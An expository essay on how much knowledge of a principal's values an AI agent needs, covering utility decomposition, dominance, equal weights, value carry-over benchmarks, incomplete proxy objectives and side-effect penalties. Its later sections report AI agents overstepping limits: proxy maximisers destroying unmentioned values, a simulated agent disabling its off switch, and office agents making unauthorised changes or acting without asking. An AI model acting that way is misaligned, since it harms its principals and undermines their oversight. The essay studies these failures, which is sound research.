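Good results in different areas reinforce each other if $k$ is positive and can partly replace each other if it is negative. For two areas with weights of 0.4 each, the second equation gives $k = 1.25$. A good job or a good school alone is then worth 0.4, and the two together are worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. This family would choose the all-or-nothing coin toss, which is worth 0.5 on average, over the toss that always brings exactly one good thing, which is worth 0.4.

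The multiplicative form has $n + 1$ constants, but an agent that has learned the $n$ weights can calculate $k$ from the second equation. The form needs so few constants because it uses the same $k$ for every combination of areas. It requires that preferences within a group of areas of any size not depend on what happens in the other areas.

If that independence holds only for each area individually, any group of areas may interact in its own way. Every possible group then needs its own constant, and $n$ areas form $2^n - 1$ groups.

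| Assumption | Number of constants | 3 areas | 6 areas | 10 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values simply add | $n$ | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Multiplicative form | $n + 1$, tied by one equation | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Any areas may interact | $2^n - 1$ | 7 | 63 | 1,023 |

Asking about 1,023 constants at one question a minute would take about 17 hours, and each new area would more than double that time. If values add, a tenth area takes no longer to ask about than the second did. A broader task therefore requires more extensive value knowledge in every row, but the requirement grows exponentially only when values interact.

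Real preferences are probably in between. In the family's move, the job may interact with money, money with the choice of school, and the school with the child's friendships, while the job and the friendships have little to do with each other. The agent would then need four weights for single areas and three for pairs, or seven constants instead of fifteen. Ten areas linked in a similar chain would need nineteen instead of 1,023.

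Decision analysts call this middle course generalised additive independence, or GAI. It adds up values over groups of areas, and the groups may overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier tried it on a car-rental problem in which 26 features allow nearly 62 billion combinations. They used 13 groups of at most five features each, so they could describe all of a customer's preferences with 378 numbers. Joining the groups takes at most 26 questions about complete cars.

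Overlapping groups make local questions harder to interpret. If money belongs to both the job group and the school group, some of its value can move from one group's score to the other's without changing any total. Braziunas and Boutilier give an example in which two results in one group score 10 and 5 under one way of dividing the value and 5 and 10 under another, even though the person's preferences over complete outcomes stay the same. So a question about the job and money has a definite answer only when it also specifies the school. In this setting, a question about a local preference has to specify the neighbouring areas but can leave out everything further away.

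The agent also has to know which areas interact. This is value knowledge too, and an agent could know every weight for a single area and still lack it. Braziunas and Boutilier take the groups as given and leave open how to discover them.

### Better in each area and worse overall

Ha and Haddawy construct a case in which that gap leads to the wrong choice. Their example is abstract, but its two areas could be the job and the school in the family's move. Suppose the move's value is the job's score multiplied by the school's, so that a hopeless job or a hopeless school makes the move worthless, however good the other is. Plans A and B lead to three possible results with different probabilities.

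| Result | Job | School | Overall | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best job, worst school | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Worst job, best school | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both below average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Plan A has an expected job score of 1/2. Plan B's is 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/12, so A is better for the job. By the same calculation, A is also better for the school. But A always ends in a worthless move, so its overall value is 0, while B's is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18.

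If the family hired one adviser on jobs and another on schools, both would recommend the plan that is certain to fail, even if each knew the family's preferences in their own area perfectly. Neither would know that the family needs both the job and the school. Giving each area a weight wouldn't help, since the two count equally here. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a broad task safe by splitting it among narrow agents.

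The problem arises only under a particular combination of circumstances. Ha and Haddawy prove that a plan which is at least as good in every area is at least as good overall if the values of the areas simply add up, or if the results in different areas are statistically independent under each plan. If the job and the school varied independently under both plans, with the same expected scores as before, A would be worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and B only 5/12 × 5/12, or about 0.17, so the local advice would be right. It would also be right if the results were certain and the family's ranking of jobs didn't depend on the school, nor its ranking of schools on the job.

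In a family's life, however, results in different areas are probably rarely independent. A move to an expensive district may get the children into a better school but strain the budget.

### Trade-offs the agent never has to ask about

The weights counted so far are those needed to rank every possible outcome. An agent only has to choose among the options it has, which can take far fewer weights.

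Suppose the dinner could be on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. Work gets harder as the deadline approaches, so Wednesday scores 0.6 for work and Thursday 0.2. The deadline has passed by Friday evening, so Friday scores 1. The match is also on Friday, the only one of the three days when the friend is free. Wednesday and Thursday both allow the parent to see the match and neither suits the friend, so they differ only in work, where Wednesday is better. Thursday is therefore a dominated option, and the agent can drop it without knowing any weights.

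The choice between Wednesday and Friday depends on the weights, but the agent doesn't need to learn all three. It can settle the choice by asking whether having the friend there and the deadline out of the way would make up for missing the match.

Ha and Haddawy built this approach into a planning program and tested it on the treatment of blood clots in the deep veins. The program judged each plan by a weighted sum of four attributes: death, a clot reaching the lungs, bleeding and cost. Dropping the dominated plans cut the initial 1,022 to 91 without using any weights. Setting the weights for bleeding and lung clots at a ratio of 1 to 2 left 25 plans, and a second ratio, comparing those two complications with death, left 4. The program had not yet used any trade-off between health and money, which may be the one doctors are most reluctant to give.

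To choose its next question, the program looks for the two attributes that rank the remaining plans most differently. If two attributes rank the plans in nearly the same order, it hardly matters which one has more weight. In Ha and Haddawy's 500 simulated trials, a question about the two most opposed attributes eliminated on average 89 per cent as many plans as the best possible question would have, compared with 65 per cent for a question about a random pair.

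This is a strong argument against treating the table of constants as a list of things an agent must know. But dominance rules out fewer options as a task gets broader, because one option dominates another only if it is at least as good in every area. If fifty options are ranked randomly and independently in each area, on average about 11 are undominated with three areas, about 35 with six and about 48 with ten. A broader task therefore has more weights and fewer options that the agent can reject without knowing those weights. Real options may be easier to rule out than random ones, since a badly planned move can easily be worse in every respect.

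Good questions still help when dominance does not. In the car-rental problem, Braziunas and Boutilier simulated customers and had a program choose each question by its expected improvement to the final choice. Each customer's preferences had 378 parameters, but after an average of 20 to 30 questions, no single further question was expected to improve the choice. However, the program was given the weights that combine the groups, so the simulation shows a saving only in learning preferences within each group.

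### How well equal weights do

An agent could also skip the questions about weights and treat every area as equally important, which works better than it sounds. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews five studies in which people or formulas predicted something from several measurements. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the true results, so 1 would be perfect. Each formula put the measurements on a common scale and added them up. The random formulas used weights of random size with the right sign, and their figures are averages over 10,000 attempts per study. The optimal formulas used the weights that fitted the data best.

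| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

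Equal weights beat the human judges every time and came fairly close to the optimum in most cases. Dawes says the best weights lie on a "flat maximum", meaning that moderate changes to them barely change the result.

The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its measurements in pairs and adding the products, so the true rule consisted entirely of interactions. Adding the measurements with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. A sum can approximate this kind of rule well because increasing one measurement always raised the value, whatever the others were. An agent may therefore lose less by ignoring interactions than the $2^n - 1$ constants suggest.

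Four of these five studies were about predicting facts, though, such as a student's future grades. Dawes also describes a decision that involved values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights and had ballistics experts rate the bullets, which led to a bullet that all the parties accepted.

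The bullet they found was better on all three criteria than the one the police were then using, so preferring it to the old one required no weights. Equal weights were needed only to choose among the eight undominated bullets. They were also less neutral than they look, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Weighting the three criteria equally therefore counted nearly the same harm twice and gave it roughly two-thirds of the total weight. An agent that weighs all areas of a family's life equally has the same problem, since splitting the child's schooling into education and friends would double its influence.

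The most serious limitation is that equal weights work well when options that are good in one area tend to be good in others. Dawes notes that the flat maximum generally requires that the measurements not be negatively correlated. He gives the example of two people who score options in areas $X$ and $Y$, one by $X + 2Y$ and the other by $2X + Y$. If the two areas are uncorrelated and equally variable, their scores have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. For areas with a correlation of $r$, the figure becomes

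$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}.$$

The correlation between the two people's scores is 0.93 when $r$ is 0.5, 0.50 when $r$ is −0.5, and zero when $r$ is −0.8, where knowing how one person scores an option doesn't help to guess how the other scores it.

Dropping dominated options pushes the remaining ones towards exactly this situation. With two areas, any undominated option that is better in one must be worse in the other, so the two rankings are opposites. The two ways of saving questions therefore don't combine well. In the dinner example, equal weights favour Friday, by 2 points to 1.6. For a parent who gives the match a weight of 0.6 and the other two areas 0.2 each, Wednesday wins by 0.72 to 0.40. (How exactly an agent must know such weights depends on what a mistake would cost, which is a matter of stakes.)

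### Do values carry over from one area to another?

An agent would also have less to learn for a broad task if it could apply what it learned about someone's values in one area to others. A parent who always chooses the doctor who explains things thoroughly might want the same from a school, and an agent that noticed the pattern could ask one less question.

To do this, the agent has to pick up the value behind a choice rather than an incidental feature of it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do. It gives the example of a patient whose preferred doctors all took time to explain and all happened to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient values explanation or that the patient likes family doctors. It would become clear which was right only when a specialist who took time to explain was available.

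The benchmark deliberately creates this situation. It shows a model between 5 and 40 choices by a user who always prefers, for example, an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and behaves consistently. It then swaps the pairing, and the model must predict whether the user would prefer a consistent tool that avoids harm or an adaptive one that corrects errors. Predicting the tool that avoids harm counts as generalising the deeper value. Human checkers correctly matched the options to their values and styles 98 per cent of the time.

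Nine models, giving 104,725 answers in total, followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, and explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 per cent.

A low score doesn't clearly show a mistake, since the user's choices fit both explanations perfectly and some people do care more about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this. The result with explicit instructions is more informative because it removes the ambiguity about what the model should do. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to struggle to recognise the value behind a pattern of choices. All nine models are now old, and the newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.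 The examples and the test question also came from the same setting, such as healthcare or finance, so the benchmark tests an ability needed for carry-over between settings but doesn't test carry-over itself.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *HugAgent*. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning (the rules on what may be built where), then had models predict each person's views on what counts for or against a policy. GPT-4o was right 74.66 per cent of the time when given the person's interview on the same topic. When given their interview on a different topic, it was right 58.56 per cent of the time, less than a tenth of a percentage point better than with only basic demographic facts (58.49 per cent). Always giving the most common answer would have scored 65.77 per cent.

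Slightly more of the benefit carried over between topics when the task was to predict how people would change their minds in response to new information. GPT-4o scored 39.83 per cent with demographics, 44.64 per cent with information on the other topic and 63.11 per cent with information on the same topic, so about a fifth of the benefit remained when the topic changed. Opinions on policy mix values with beliefs about how the world works, and people may be less consistent across topics than carry-over requires. GPT-4o is also an old model.

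Two results are more encouraging. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes a system that writes a plain-language summary of what a user seems to prefer. When summaries based on behaviour in one domain, such as recommendations, were used for the same user in another, such as dialogue, they helped substantially more than the alternative methods did. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), language models played strategic games while acting out assigned personalities. Preferences inferred from their choices in one game predicted their choices in another almost as well as the original instructions did, but assigned personalities are presumably tidier than real ones.

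Evidence from real people's daily lives is more mixed. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected between 28 and 44 days of logs from each of 42 people, who also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then removed all the entries for one area of life and tested how well three sizes of GPT-5 could still answer questions about that area. Removing the leisure entries lowered accuracy on leisure questions by 12.8 percentage points. The corresponding loss was 2.5 points for social life and wellbeing and only 0.7 points for daily routine.

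So the other areas could stand in for routine but not for leisure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that signs of a person's routine, such as when they wake and go to bed, show up in the rest of the log. That looks more like inferring a fact about someone's habits than applying a value from one area to another. Also, a model wrote about half of the log entries using a summary of the person's survey answers, which may have spread clues more evenly across areas than real life does.

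Even if an agent's knowledge of a person's values carried over perfectly within each area of life, the agent would not know how the person weighs one area against another. For example, it could learn that a parent values thoroughness in both doctors and teachers without learning how much health matters to the parent relative to schooling. Some of the questions in *JARVIS-Bench* require a model to combine several areas, and these were the hardest for the models. Given the full log, a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's own answers, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 54 models tested, answered 67.1 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 73.2 per cent of all questions.

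## What if the agent changes things the principal never mentioned?

A narrow assignment can have broad effects. So far, breadth has meant how many areas of life the principal hands over, but an agent can also affect areas the principal didn't hand over. Suppose the consultant asks for the cheapest quiet room in Lyon, and the agent finds that arriving on Sunday instead of Monday saves €60. It books the Sunday arrival and pays partly with loyalty points. The consultant asked only for a room, but loses half a weekend with their family and some points they were saving for a holiday.

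The consultant could have ruled this out in advance, but hardly anyone writes instructions that complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this to a problem lawyers and economists know from contracts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop. People leave such terms out because they can't foresee every case, or because drafting takes effort and they expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary prompts, which omit constraints the user took for granted and alternatives the user had already rejected.

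These gaps do no harm if the agent leaves the rest of the principal's life alone. They do harm when the agent uses up things the principal didn't mention to improve the things they did.

### Four attributes and one limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that changes things its principal never mentioned. The principal cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a constraint prevents them from all increasing together. The agent's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

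Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100:

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

Because each attribute is squared, raising it by 1 uses more of the 100 the higher it already is. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. The best balance is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20.

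Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. If the agent raises the two named attributes together and always uses the whole limit, the system goes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total value |
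|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, because revenue and engagement start out in short supply, but it is a bad one after 5. In the last step, the agent gains 0.14 on its proxy by wiping out all the remaining diversity and well-being.

Naming more attributes helps. Under the same limit, an agent that maximises one attribute ends with a total of 10, and one that maximises three ends with 17.32. The second total is higher than the 16 that agent started from, so an incomplete objective isn't always worse than having no agent.

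### When the loss has no limit

The floor at zero keeps the loss in this example fairly small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any level of value, however low, an agent that pursues a fixed proxy as far as it can will eventually bring the principal to that level or below it, provided the proxy omits an attribute that can fall far enough.

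The theorem also places a condition on the trade-offs. For any chosen level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the possible states at or above any given level form a compact set.) If this condition fails, the theorem's conclusion does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

Two small cases show why the condition matters. Let $x$ be the principal's work and $y$ their friendships, both measured from their current levels, and suppose each unit added to one is taken from the other. If the principal's value is $x + y$, the total stays at zero however much the agent trades. Suppose instead that the value is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so that each further gain adds less and each further loss subtracts more. The value starts at −2. Moving one unit from friendships to work lowers it to about −3.1,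 moving three units lowers it to about −20, and moving ten lowers it to about −22,000. An agent whose proxy is work alone will make all of these moves, and only a lower limit on friendships would stop it.

In this model, knowing more precisely how the principal values the named attributes doesn't make up for leaving others out. The theorem covers every continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it names, even one with exactly the right trade-offs between those attributes.

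But a proxy can be wrong without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the model should also cover proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the principal's real values. That is probably closer to how an AI model trained on human writing would go wrong.

Cross and colleagues find that such proxies can fail too. They show how small the error can be with a simpler example, in which an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The humans give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one turn, depending on which one, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. An agent could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a value of 1, and so choose to crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no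 outcome perfect, any test that allows even one wrong value will pass some proxy like this.

This result shows that a disastrous proxy can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. In that respect it is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under their conditions, every incomplete proxy leads to a bad outcome.

### What the remedies ask of the agent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then change the model in three ways that let the principal benefit. In the simplest, the agent leaves the unmentioned attributes exactly as they are, so any gain on a correctly weighted proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example, though, diversity and well-being, at 7 each, together use 98 of the 100, so revenue and engagement can't rise and the total stays at 16.

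An agent that works this way needs no trade-off weights for the unmentioned attributes, but it must know what they are to tell what to leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the list of these attributes to be long and largely unknown. The agent's knowledge of its principal's values can therefore be less precise, but it needs nearly the same extent as before.

Another option is to keep changing what the proxy names. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

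$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is the principal's value and $C$ is the amount of the shared limit in use. It measures how much the principal gains from a little more of the attribute, relative to what it uses up. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being have one of about 0.07. The principal names the two most sensitive attributes and reconsiders at each check-in. If the principal checks when all four attributes have reached 5, their sensitivities are equal and it is time to stop, with the total at 20.

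Here the agent only ever needs to know about two attributes, because the principal keeps track of the rest, which is difficult. The designer left well-being out of the proxy because it is hard to measure, and for the same reason may not notice at a check-in that it has fallen.

The method also assumes that the agent wastes nothing, meaning it cuts diversity only when that makes room for more revenue or engagement. Without this assumption, the agent might destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. Progress can also stall early. If three attributes are at 4 and the other is at 7.21, the total is 19.21, but the three are equally sensitive, so a principal who can name only two of them is no longer guaranteed any improvement.

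Combining the two approaches solves that problem. At each check-in, the principal names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others constant. In the example, the agent first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which brings the total to 18. It then does the same with well-being and engagement, which brings the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this always converges on the best possible state. The agent needs to know only one trade-off at a time, but it must be able to hold everything else constant, and the principal must be able to compare all the attributes at every check-in.

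### How fast the agent works and how often anyone looks

Suppose the agent in the example raises revenue and engagement by 1 each per week. A principal who checks after four weeks finds the system at its best. After six weeks the total is back at 16, and it soon falls to 14.14. If the agent works twice as fast, it passes the best point after two weeks and has done all the damage shortly after the third week, so the check-in at four weeks is too late to prevent it.

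Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the general condition in terms of the agent's top speed $\varepsilon$ and the time $\delta$ between check-ins. The agent can move the world a distance of at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between check-ins. The principal is sure to gain as long as the proxy is a good guide everywhere within that distance. An agent that works twice as fast therefore needs check-ins twice as often, or a proxy that stays accurate over twice the distance, which may mean naming more attributes.

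This condition doesn't depend on the length of the task. With weekly check-ins, a system that runs for ten years can meet it as easily as one that runs for a month. A slow agent with no check-ins might finish a short task before its proxy goes wrong. Foster and colleagues likewise found that length alone did not require an agent to know more when it learned by imitation. But if nobody checks on the agent, a longer task gives it more time to reach the point where the unmentioned attributes matter.

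### Penalties for side effects

If an agent could measure its overall effect on the world, it might leave things alone without a list of what the principal cares about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving a powerful AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ is how much the penalty counts. To work out $R$, the AI compares the future it expects with the future it would expect if nobody had switched it on. Every action changes something, if only the position of some atoms, so the comparison has to be coarse. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The principal needn't care about any of them. The hope is that an AI couldn't do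 anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

This replaces a great many trade-off weights with one number, $\mu$, which is hard to choose. One could start with a $\mu$ so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe value in between. They also concede that people want a low *negative* impact, and that nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. Another of their penalties measures whether the AI makes a difference by the standards of a large set of possible value systems, which they would choose so that it probably includes human ones. Choosing that set again requires some knowledge of human values, though only a very rough kind.

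Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested similar penalties on simple simulated agents. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, because the reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not.

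Their penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state used for comparison, $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Three vases that may each be whole or broken have eight possible states, and an agent can reach all eight while the vases are whole. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.875. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to where it was, gives the maximum penalty for the first vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the other two.

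The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of $s'$, the state used for comparison. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems. In another test, some versions of the penalty did not stop the agent from disabling its off switch, which in practice would make check-ins useless.

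Values come into this method at two points. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight settings for the strength of the penalty and kept the one that did best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so breaking a jam jar counts as much as breaking an heirloom. The researchers suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, but an agent that does this is learning its principal's values.

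A related method penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of that penalty during use instead of keeping it fixed, and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. This makes the penalty easier to set, though presumably someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

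### Can an agent recognise harm without knowing values?

Some alignment researchers think that low impact can't substitute for values, because "large" and "dangerous" mean nothing apart from what people care about. Physical size is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Shifting the planets' orbits very slightly over a billion years would move far more matter than killing every human being, but hardly anyone would mind the shift. Foresight makes the problem worse. Nobody blames a person who switches on a fan for the weather a month later, but an agent that could predict the fan would send a hurricane towards a city would have to take the city into account.

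Others agree that harm depends on values but deny that the agent must therefore know all of them. A good personal assistant knows roughly what people object to, avoids it, and asks when in doubt. If there is no time to ask, the assistant can usually choose not to act. Judging whether most people would accept an action takes much less knowledge than finding the best action for a particular person, and an AI model trained on human writing probably already has much of the knowledge needed to judge what most people would accept.

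There are two good objections to this. First, doing nothing is not a safe default for an agent that is driving a car or running a power grid, although one could keep cautious agents away from such jobs. Second, a written test of acceptability is another incomplete proxy, so a capable agent searching for plans that pass it may well find one that passes because it violates something the test left out.

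The two sides are closer than they seem, since both accept that the agent needs some knowledge of its principal's values. The cautious assistant needs extensive knowledge, because it must have some idea of the many things its principal would mind. That knowledge can be very imprecise as long as one of the assistant's options leaves all those things more or less alone. The agent in Lyon doesn't have to know what a Sunday at home is worth to the consultant, only that it might be worth more than €60 and that Monday is still available. An agent needs precise knowledge when every option damages something and it has nobody to ask. How often that happens surely depends on the job, and it may happen more often to agents powerful enough to affect many things at once.

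### Side effects in office work

Office software is a good place to look for side effects because an email, a meeting and a support ticket may all concern the same customer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 AI models on 201 small office tasks and recorded every change that the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and there is a linked internal ticket about the same outage. An agent that sends the reply and then comments on the ticket has done what the user asked, but has also made a change the user didn't request.

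The 11 models tested, all since overtaken by newer ones, made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 9.4 per cent when the item in question stood alone, but 22.1 per cent when it belonged to a thread or series and 21.0 per cent when related records existed in other tools. The tasks in these groups also differed in other ways, so the links between items may not have caused the higher rates, but the pattern fits the idea that the breadth of a task's effects depends on more than the request.

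The models went wrong most often on ambiguous requests. For example, if a user asked the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" and there were two, the agent was supposed to ask which one. The models had explicit instructions to ask, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. Among successful runs on the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1 per cent included an unauthorised change.

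These failures don't show that the models knew too little about what their users valued. An agent can leave a ticket alone without knowing how much the user cares about it, and with the two emails it only had to notice that it didn't know which one the user meant. The benchmark also measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it did harm, and some users would be glad of the extra comment. Telling three of the models to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but lowered their success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Training may not easily teach agents to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of an agent learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

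Tests like these count only the changes an agent makes, and ignore what it reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases in which looking is itself the irreversible step, because once the agent has read something it can no longer make a change that it needs to make. (Something similar happens to a shopper who opens a sealed product and loses the right to return it.)

Side effects also seem hard to identify afterwards, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on check-ins. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), AI judges reviewed long computer tasks and classified what had gone wrong. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7 per cent of the critical mistakes but only 24.1 per cent of the bad side effects, and no other judge labelled more than 12.1 per cent of the side effects correctly. A judge that chose the wrong label may still have noticed that something was wrong. But a principal who relied on its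 report could correct the wrong thing, and the proxy would still leave out whatever the agent had damaged.

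## Do higher stakes need more value knowledge?

If every sum in the choice between the two Lyon hotels is multiplied by ten, Hotel A comes to €1,800 a night instead of €180, counting the consultant's dislike of noise, and Hotel B comes to €2,000 instead of €200. A is still the better choice, and B would still be better only if quiet were worth more than twice as much to the consultant as avoiding the walk. The agent therefore needs no more knowledge of the consultant's values than it did at the lower prices.

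This holds for any choice, because multiplying the value of every result by $k$ also multiplies every option's expected value by $k$, which leaves the options in the same order. That is a good argument that stakes alone don't affect which trade-offs bear on a choice. But the burden of asking doesn't grow with the stakes. The consultant takes the same half-minute to answer a question about noise whether the room costs €140 or €1,400.

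### What a question is worth

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out a way to compare the two, called the value of information. It is the expected value of the choice an agent would make after hearing an answer, minus the expected value of the choice it would make now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Here $b$ is what the agent currently believes about its principal, and $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best option given those beliefs. The question $q$ has possible answers $y$, each with probability $p(y)$, and $b_y$ is what the agent would believe after hearing $y$.

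Suppose an agent is 70 per cent sure that its principal prefers A to B. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent acts now, it picks A and can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks and gets a perfectly reliable answer, it is certain of 10, so the answer is worth 3. A question that costs the principal 5 in time and annoyance isn't worth asking. At a hundred times the stakes, the same answer is worth 300 and the question still costs 5, so the agent should obviously ask. (The switch comes when the right choice is worth about 17.)

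The agent has the same doubt in both cases, and the same question would resolve it. The only difference is how much effort or delay the agent should accept to get an answer.

A question has no value at any stakes if no answer to it would change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can't reach the principal, only a colleague who is right about the principal's tastes six times in ten. If the colleague says B, the agent's confidence in A falls from 70 to about 61 per cent, and it still picks A. The agent picks A whatever the colleague says, so raising the stakes a hundredfold would still leave the value of asking at zero.

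The same arithmetic applies when the agent is unsure about several trade-offs. Suppose there are five, and learning each one separately would add 3, 1, 0.4, 0.06 and 0 to the expected value of the choice. If asking each question reduces that value by 5, no trade-off is worth asking about. Two are worth asking about at ten times the stakes, and four at a hundred times, but the fifth never is. Higher stakes can therefore increase the extent of the value knowledge an agent should have, by making it worth asking about trade-offs that were always relevant but too minor before.

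### Systems that ask when it pays

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes an early program built on this principle. The program advised pregnant women on whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depended considerably on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes. A uniform recommendation, such as testing every woman over 35, therefore suited few of them well.

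The program starts with a probability distribution over preferences, based on interviews with other women. At each step it works out the best advice so far and the expected loss from giving it now. If that loss is above a set limit, it asks the question with the highest value of information. The questions are gambles like the one about the football match.

The model had 108 outcomes, so a full interview would have been very long. With a fairly loose limit on the expected loss, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. With a tighter limit, the average rose to between 5.9 and 9.0. The worst loss in any case fell from 0.28 to 0.087, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

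Because that scale is relative, tightening the limit is equivalent to raising the stakes without accepting a larger loss. The tighter limit required a handful of extra questions, but the test was small, with preferences from only 51 women.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives every question an explicit penalty and points out that a program that judges questions one at a time may never start asking. If no single answer could change the best option, the program values every question at zero, even when several answers together would change it.

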